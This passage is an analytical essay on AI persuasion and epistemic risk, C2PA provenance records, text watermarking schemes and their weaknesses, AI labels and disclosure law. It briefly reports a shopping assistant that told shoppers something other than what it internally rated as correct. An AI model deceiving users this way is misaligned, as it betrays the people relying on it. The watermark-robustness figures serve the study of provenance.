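Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far in also claiming that nothing inside a model separates true continuations of a text from false ones, on the grounds that it only follows likely sequences of words. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained often gave a high probability to the right option while telling the shopper something else, which suggests that it did distinguish true from false internally. A system that predicts words can also be reliable on many subjects, whatever else it lacks.

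A comment published by Science Media Centre Spain presents the persuasion experiments as evidence of Epistemia, because the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. It concludes that influence comes from "volume and fluency" rather than understanding. The experiments support the point about volume, but they can't show whether participants evaluated the claims or were persuaded only by how many there were.

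*Beyond Epistemia*, published in July 2026, accepts the warning but looks for the cause outside the model. It argues that text which makes sense and looks like the result of an inquiry has become separated from the practices that could back it up, such as tracing sources, inviting criticism and having somebody answer for mistakes. The paper calls this separation "epistemic schizologia". It can affect true statements as well as false ones, for instance when an answer presents a disputed interpretation as settled. The letters on Freelancer.com are a simple example. A letter that discussed the details of a job used to come from somebody who had spent a minute or two reading about it, but now somebody can send the same letter without reading about the job at all.

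The two papers disagree about what would help. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard additions such as document retrieval as partial remedies that can make Epistemia worse, because they make answers look more authoritative. *Beyond Epistemia* replies with an invented case in which two doctors use the same language model. One only asks it questions. The other uses a system that shows passages from an approved guideline separately from the model's summary, displays conflicts between sources, and requires her to verify and sign each statement before it enters a patient's record. The model is no more capable in the second case, but the doctor can see what supports an answer, and there is someone to hold responsible if it is wrong.

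This works only if the doctor checks. A busy doctor may sign statements without comparing them with the guideline, just as people trusted chatbot answers whose citations they never opened. The guideline would then add authority without scrutiny, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the summaries and counting how many reach the records under each arrangement.

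### Checking the steps

One reply to the super-persuasion argument is that people can check an argument step by step, no matter where it came from. If a chatbot tells Cleo that £140 a year is less than £12 a month, she can do the division herself. The arithmetic then justifies her belief, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the chatbot is. The same holds for a reader who can follow a mathematical proof line by line.

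Few everyday arguments are like this. McKenna points out that people can assess some arguments from their logic or from facts they already know, but often an argument rests on data they cannot evaluate, so they have to judge whether the source is trustworthy. Checking also takes time, and people have little of it in a fast conversation with a chatbot.

Even if Ben checked the campaign's whole case, he would not learn about the cost it left out. Unlike a valid proof, a good argument for a tram line can be overturned by one more fact. People also overlook errors, and training can select for the errors they overlook, as it did with the faulty programs in the study by Wen and colleagues.

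Institutions could do some of the checking. Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, analyse how speakers can break trust by making it impossible to audit the chain of inferences behind a public statement. They outline methods for auditing such chains and repairing breaches of trust. One audit could serve many readers, but auditors would have to choose which arguments to examine, since generating an argument takes much less work than auditing it.

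People may also become worse at checking arguments. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on three ways AI could damage people's ability to form accurate beliefs: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (leaving mental work to a machine), and feedback loops. Yang and colleagues think AI makes cognitive offloading possible in a way that earlier technologies did not, and that people's own abilities could decline as a result. This could answer McKenna's question about why people would stop examining arguments, although the risk of decline doesn't establish that people have already lost some of that ability.

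Feedback loops arise when people and AI systems learn from each other's output, which narrows the range of ideas that both draw on. Yang and colleagues say this is already happening. It also makes checking a second source less useful, because two chatbots that learned from similar text may repeat the same argument with the same mistake. Yang and colleagues expect the three mechanisms to strengthen one another. For example, someone who has lost practice at checking arguments is easier to persuade, and may then spread the argument further.

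Hackenburg, Costello, Pennycook and Rand helped write the review and also ran several of the main persuasion experiments, so its account of persuasion is not independent confirmation of their results. The review holds that AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", but that this won't happen by default.

### Track records and general distrust

A good track record can remove a defeater, just as a test can show that a thermometer works, but an anonymous argument has no track record. A record also covers only the kind of use that produced it. A model that is accurate when people ask it for information can be much less accurate when a campaign tells it to persuade them.

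Relying on records also makes it harder for newcomers to gain trust. On Freelancer.com, 71% of the workers who applied for jobs before ChatGPT's release had not yet won one there. A careful cover letter let them show what they could do. If employers now rely on ratings instead, a good programmer without ratings may struggle to get the first job that would earn her one.

Distrusting all arguments is easier, but it discards true claims along with false ones. When AI writes half the arguments in the example, a convincing argument still justifies raising confidence from 50% to 58%, and a reader who ignores all arguments loses that evidence. She isn't neutral either, because she keeps whatever she already believed, including anything that earlier arguments or her feed wrongly convinced her of. The people who refused to argue with a debunking chatbot because it was a computer kept their conspiracy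 theories this way.

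## Provenance records, watermarks and AI labels

A reader who distrusts every argument rejects good ones along with bad. She could judge them better if she knew which ones people had written. In the earlier example, where AI writes half the arguments, a convincing argument justifies 58% confidence in its conclusion. If labels identified every AI-written argument, a convincing argument without one would justify 75% confidence, as it did before AI wrote any.

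Companies and lawmakers are trying three ways to show where content came from. A provenance record is signed data about a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. A watermark is a statistical pattern in generated content that a detector can find. An AI label is a notice that the reader can see.

### One photograph from camera to feed

Content Credentials are provenance records that follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Some cameras, editing programs and image generators write them. OpenAI began adding them to images from its DALL-E 3 model in 2024.

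If the photograph of a boarded-up shop in Ada's feed came from a local newspaper, its provenance record would build up in steps like those in the workflow C2PA describes.

1. The camera writes a set of statements, such as the time, the model of camera and the fact that a camera took the picture.
2. It also computes a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes even one pixel, and adds this to the statements.
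3. The camera wraps the statements in what C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls a claim. It then signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the private one.
4. A picture editor crops and brightens the photograph. This changes the hash, so the editing program writes a new record with the edits, a new hash and its own signature, and stores the camera's record inside it.
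5. The newspaper's publishing system signs the finished version, and the newspaper posts it.
6. An app on Ada's phone recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones. If everything matches, it shows an icon.

Ada can check only the last version directly. Her app does not have the uncropped picture, so it cannot recompute the camera's hash. She relies on the editing program to have checked that hash when it opened the file. The history can also have gaps. If someone crops a picture in a program that ignores the standard, the record won't list the crop, but whoever signs the next version takes responsibility for it.

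A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the content is true, as C2PA points out. The photograph captioned "Our high street after the tram" would pass every check even if the shop closed because its owner retired. The record's date could help Ada by showing that the shop closed before anyone started building a tram line.

The signer is often a device or a program. The core standard leaves out the identity of the people involved, partly to protect their privacy, although an extension lets them add it. An icon for "authentic and intact" could still look like an endorsement, much as Twitter's old badge could.

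Some valid records are also wrong about the file itself. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon camera in multiple-exposure mode could sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates. A simpler trick is to use a signing camera to photograph a generated image on a screen.

### When the record disappears

The record is usually stored inside the file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the record. If that happens, the picture looks the same, but Ada's app has no statements or signatures to check, so she can't tell whether the photograph lost its record or never had one.

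Platforms remove records too. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and only in the video's description.

C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the record online and link it to the picture by an invisible watermark or a fingerprint (a code computed from how the picture looks). An app can find this copy even after a platform has stripped the original record from the picture. If the platform compressed the picture, the hash will no longer match, but Ada could at least see where the original came from.

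C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust files without a record. A hypothetical example shows why it can't give a firmer answer. Suppose 5% of genuine photographs reach readers with a valid camera record, and 1% of fakes do. A record then has a likelihood ratio of 5, and should raise a reader's confidence that a photograph is genuine from 50% to 83%. A missing record should lower it only from 50% to 49%.

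Provenance records are most useful to an honest publisher who wants to prove where a picture came from. They do little to expose a forger, who can post a screenshot of a generated image without the record.

### The green-list test

Text loses any attached record as soon as somebody copies it into a post, so AI companies mark the choice of words instead. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposes one way to do this. Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, and a red list. The software then adds a small amount, δ, to the score of every green token, which makes the model more likely to choose one.

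If γ is 0.25 and δ is about 0.7, the odds of a green token double. A model that would have picked a green token 25% of the time now picks one 40% of the time. A reader doesn't notice, because the lists change at every token and have nothing to do with meaning.

A detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. In unmarked text their share should be close to γ, as *BiMark* (2025), a paper on a later watermark, explains. The test measures how far the count is above that:

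z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number normally varies. If γ is 0.25 and a passage of 200 tokens has 80 green ones, chance would give 50. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1, so z is 30 ÷ 6.1, or about 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues discuss a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000.

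The same watermark is much harder to find in a short or edited passage.

| Passage | Tokens | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 80 | 4.9 |
| Short extract | 50 | 20 | 2.4 |
| A quarter of tokens replaced, lists set by one preceding token | 200 | about 67 | 2.8 |
| A quarter of tokens replaced, lists set by four preceding tokens | 200 | about 57 | 1.1 |

The short extract has the same share of green tokens as the original, but 20 out of 50 could more easily occur by chance. At that share, a passage needs about 134 tokens to reach a z-score of 4.

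The rows on editing assume that someone replaces tokens at random. A token keeps its advantage only if nobody has changed it or any of the tokens that set its list. If a quarter of the tokens are replaced and one preceding token sets the list, 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of the tokens meet that condition. When four preceding tokens set it, about 24% do.

Predictable text also carries less of a watermark. If a model gives one word a 99% probability of coming next and that word is on the red list, doubling the odds of green words raises their share from 1% to only 2%. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the only suitable next word is "Mathematica". Code and lists of facts leave few choices of wording, so their watermarks are harder to detect than an essay's.

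### Watermarks in use

Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It uses the key and the preceding few words to give candidate words random scores, instead of using a green list. The candidates then compete in a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins. Words enter the tournament as often as the model would ordinarily pick them, so an odd word seldom gets in. Over many contexts, each word also wins about as often as the model would have picked it without the watermark. The detector checks whether the words in a passage have unusually high scores.

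After "The weather today was cold and", Claude might write "overcast" or "grey". A random number normally determines the choice, but a watermark uses a key and the preceding words instead. Google gave watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between those answers and unmarked ones.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI has published for its own text watermark. When OpenAI sets the detector to flag 1% of unmarked passages, it catches about 80% of watermarked passages that are 200 tokens long. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17%.

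The value of a positive result also depends on how common generated text is. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles. Suppose a fact-checker tests a 200-token passage from each of 1,000 articles, and OpenAI's model wrote 90 of the passages. The detector flags 72 of these and about 9 of the other 910, so 89% of the flagged passages come from the model. If editors changed a quarter of the words in all 90, the detector flags only about 15 of them, and the share falls to 63%. The same detector would wrongly flag about ten of 1,000 essays that students had written themselves.

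Even when the result is correct, Anthropic's watermark can show only that Claude was probably involved in a text, not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude is fully marked because Claude chose every word, even if a person did all the research and made every argument. If that person asks Claude only to fix the commas, there may be too few changes to detect. A watermark therefore doesn't show whether anybody checked the claims, which is what a reader most needs to know about an unfamiliar text.

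A watermark also works only if whoever runs the model cooperates. A model that writes persuasive text can now run on a laptop, and the user can leave the watermark out.

### Who can check for a watermark

A European Commission (2026) study judged text-marking techniques by five criteria: how well they identify generated text, how well they survive editing, how consistently they work and resist forgery, how easily people can check them, and whether one detector could work across companies. It called existing techniques promising.

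Ordinary readers can't yet check text for these watermarks. Anthropic offers a free checker for the signed records on Claude's files, but limits its text detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and to businesses with their own legal duties to check. Each company also has its own key, so a negative result from Anthropic's detector doesn't rule out that ChatGPT wrote the text. If Ada wanted to check a post about the tram, she would need access to several detectors, and the post would probably be too short for any of them.

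Outsiders would also like to know whether a company watermarks its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find out without the key by having Claude write a string of digits and then choose one of four fruits. With a watermark of this kind, the key alone should make some fruits more likely after certain digits. A published version of the test had worked on models that researchers had watermarked themselves, but it detected no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

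A small design choice could explain this. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked when the few words before it have already appeared together. If the software also counts text in the user's prompt, a model that copies digits from the prompt will write the next word unmarked. Desyatirikov showed on a small open model that this makes the test miss a working watermark, but did not show that Claude works this way.

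A redesigned test found a strong link between digits and fruits in Fable, and hardly any in two Claude models that were supposedly unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. After Anthropic began marking the other two models, one of them showed a link as strong as Fable's without refusing any requests, which favours the watermark as the explanation. But an open model with no watermark showed an equally strong link. For now, outsiders mostly have to rely on what a company says about whether it marks its text.

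### How readers respond to AI labels

A visible label needs no detector, so it could help people who would never run one. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested labels on about 1,600 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author.

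The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of the participants who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on how much people's views changed, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. The word "expert" may have made the AI sound more credible than a bare "AI-generated" tag would have.

Earlier studies disagree about whether labelling text as AI-written changes how people judge it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label named the author as AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages labelled as coming from AI less than similar messages from human authorities. In a third, learning that AI had written some advice made people think less of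 its author but didn't change their view of the advice or their willingness to use it.

Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measured. AI labels often lower people's ratings of a source or an argument, but Gallegos and colleagues found no such reduction when they measured how far people's views moved. Landes and colleagues found a similar split between how people rated ChatGPT and how far they followed its advice. Tomaino's experiments suggest that a label might make AI more persuasive in a conversation, because people argue back less.

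Ignoring a label can be rational when readers can assess a reason for themselves, because it then doesn't matter who wrote it. When they have to take a figure on trust, a label should make them check it or give it less weight. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues doesn't show which kind of claim persuaded people.

Labels that reduce belief in false claims can also reduce belief in true ones. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported two experiments on news headlines with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third the size of the effect of labelling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole headline without supervision.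 A newspaper that put this label on a careful report that AI had only shortened would lose trust for no good reason.

Labels may also affect how people judge items without them. Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made the others seem more accurate. A missing AI label might not have the same effect with text, since people know that a human can write something false, but viewers might easily take an unlabelled video for real footage.

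### The law in December 2026

The European Union now requires both hidden marks and visible labels. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies that provide AI systems must ensure that generated text, images, audio and video are "marked in a machine-readable format". According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), clear labels must also identify deepfakes and any published text on a matter of public interest that AI generated or altered. Chatbots must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI.

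These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force in July, kept that date for new systems but gave companies more time to mark the output of systems already on the market. Anthropic has since added text watermarks to its older models too, and applies them worldwide because it has no reliable way to limit them to Europe. OpenAI has been slower. According to Rijo, in October it let developers switch on the watermark and planned to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

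As CEPA, an American think tank, points out, the law's labelling duty does not apply to text that someone has genuinely reviewed or had editorial control over. This exception suits the purpose of a label better than a rule for all generated text would, because an editor's review gives readers a reason to trust an article. But readers can't see how careful the review was, and a publisher could claim the exception after only glancing at the text.

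The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply. Independent experts drew it up, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). Anthropic reports around 190 signatories.

The United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI content. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU's duties, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. The Act requires large providers to offer detection tools and to embed information about origin in generated images, video and audio, but not in text. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment will prohibit large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data and require them to let users see it. This would address the losses *The Washington Post* found, as long as the record is still in the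 file when someone uploads it.

### How often people disclose AI

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of them had no disclosure.

The real share without disclosure may be higher. The Wesleyan Media Project found such advertisements partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which makes videos with a disclaimer easier to find (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Its researchers also followed news reports and looked for signs of AI in the videos, and they describe their count as too low.

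Many of the campaigns broke no law. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws. But a law doesn't guarantee disclosure. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, describes a video in which AI-generated versions of New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, make themselves look bad. Small print identified the campaign of Hochul's opponent, Bruce Blakeman, as the sponsor, but the video never mentioned AI, although New York requires political communications to disclose its use. The state's Democratic Party filed a complaint in August.

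Commercial advertisers seem to disclose even less. Resemble AI examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files, about one in eleven, as containing AI-generated media. Only two of the flagged files disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). The company sells detection tools, so it has an interest in finding undisclosed AI, and its detector must make some mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the files without AI-generated media, about 340 of the 3,379 would be false positives, which would still leave about 3,000 AI-generated files and only two disclosures. Not all of these advertisements needed a label by law, though.

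At such rates, viewers can learn little from a missing label. Suppose half the political videos a voter sees are AI-generated and 30% of those are labelled. Out of 100 videos, 15 have a label, and AI made 35 of the other 85. A voter who assumes that unlabelled videos are genuine will be wrong about 41% of them. If 30% of the AI-written arguments in the earlier example were labelled, a convincing argument without a label would justify about 60% confidence, compared with 58% if none were labelled. If 90% were labelled, it would justify about 70%.

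Even if every video made with AI were labeled, voters could not tell from the label whether the events shown had happened. In the U.S. Senate race in Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released a video in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented speech about God and gender. Other campaigns use AI to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. "Made with AI" would be an accurate label for both kinds of video, so voters could not tell from it that Talarico never gave the speech.
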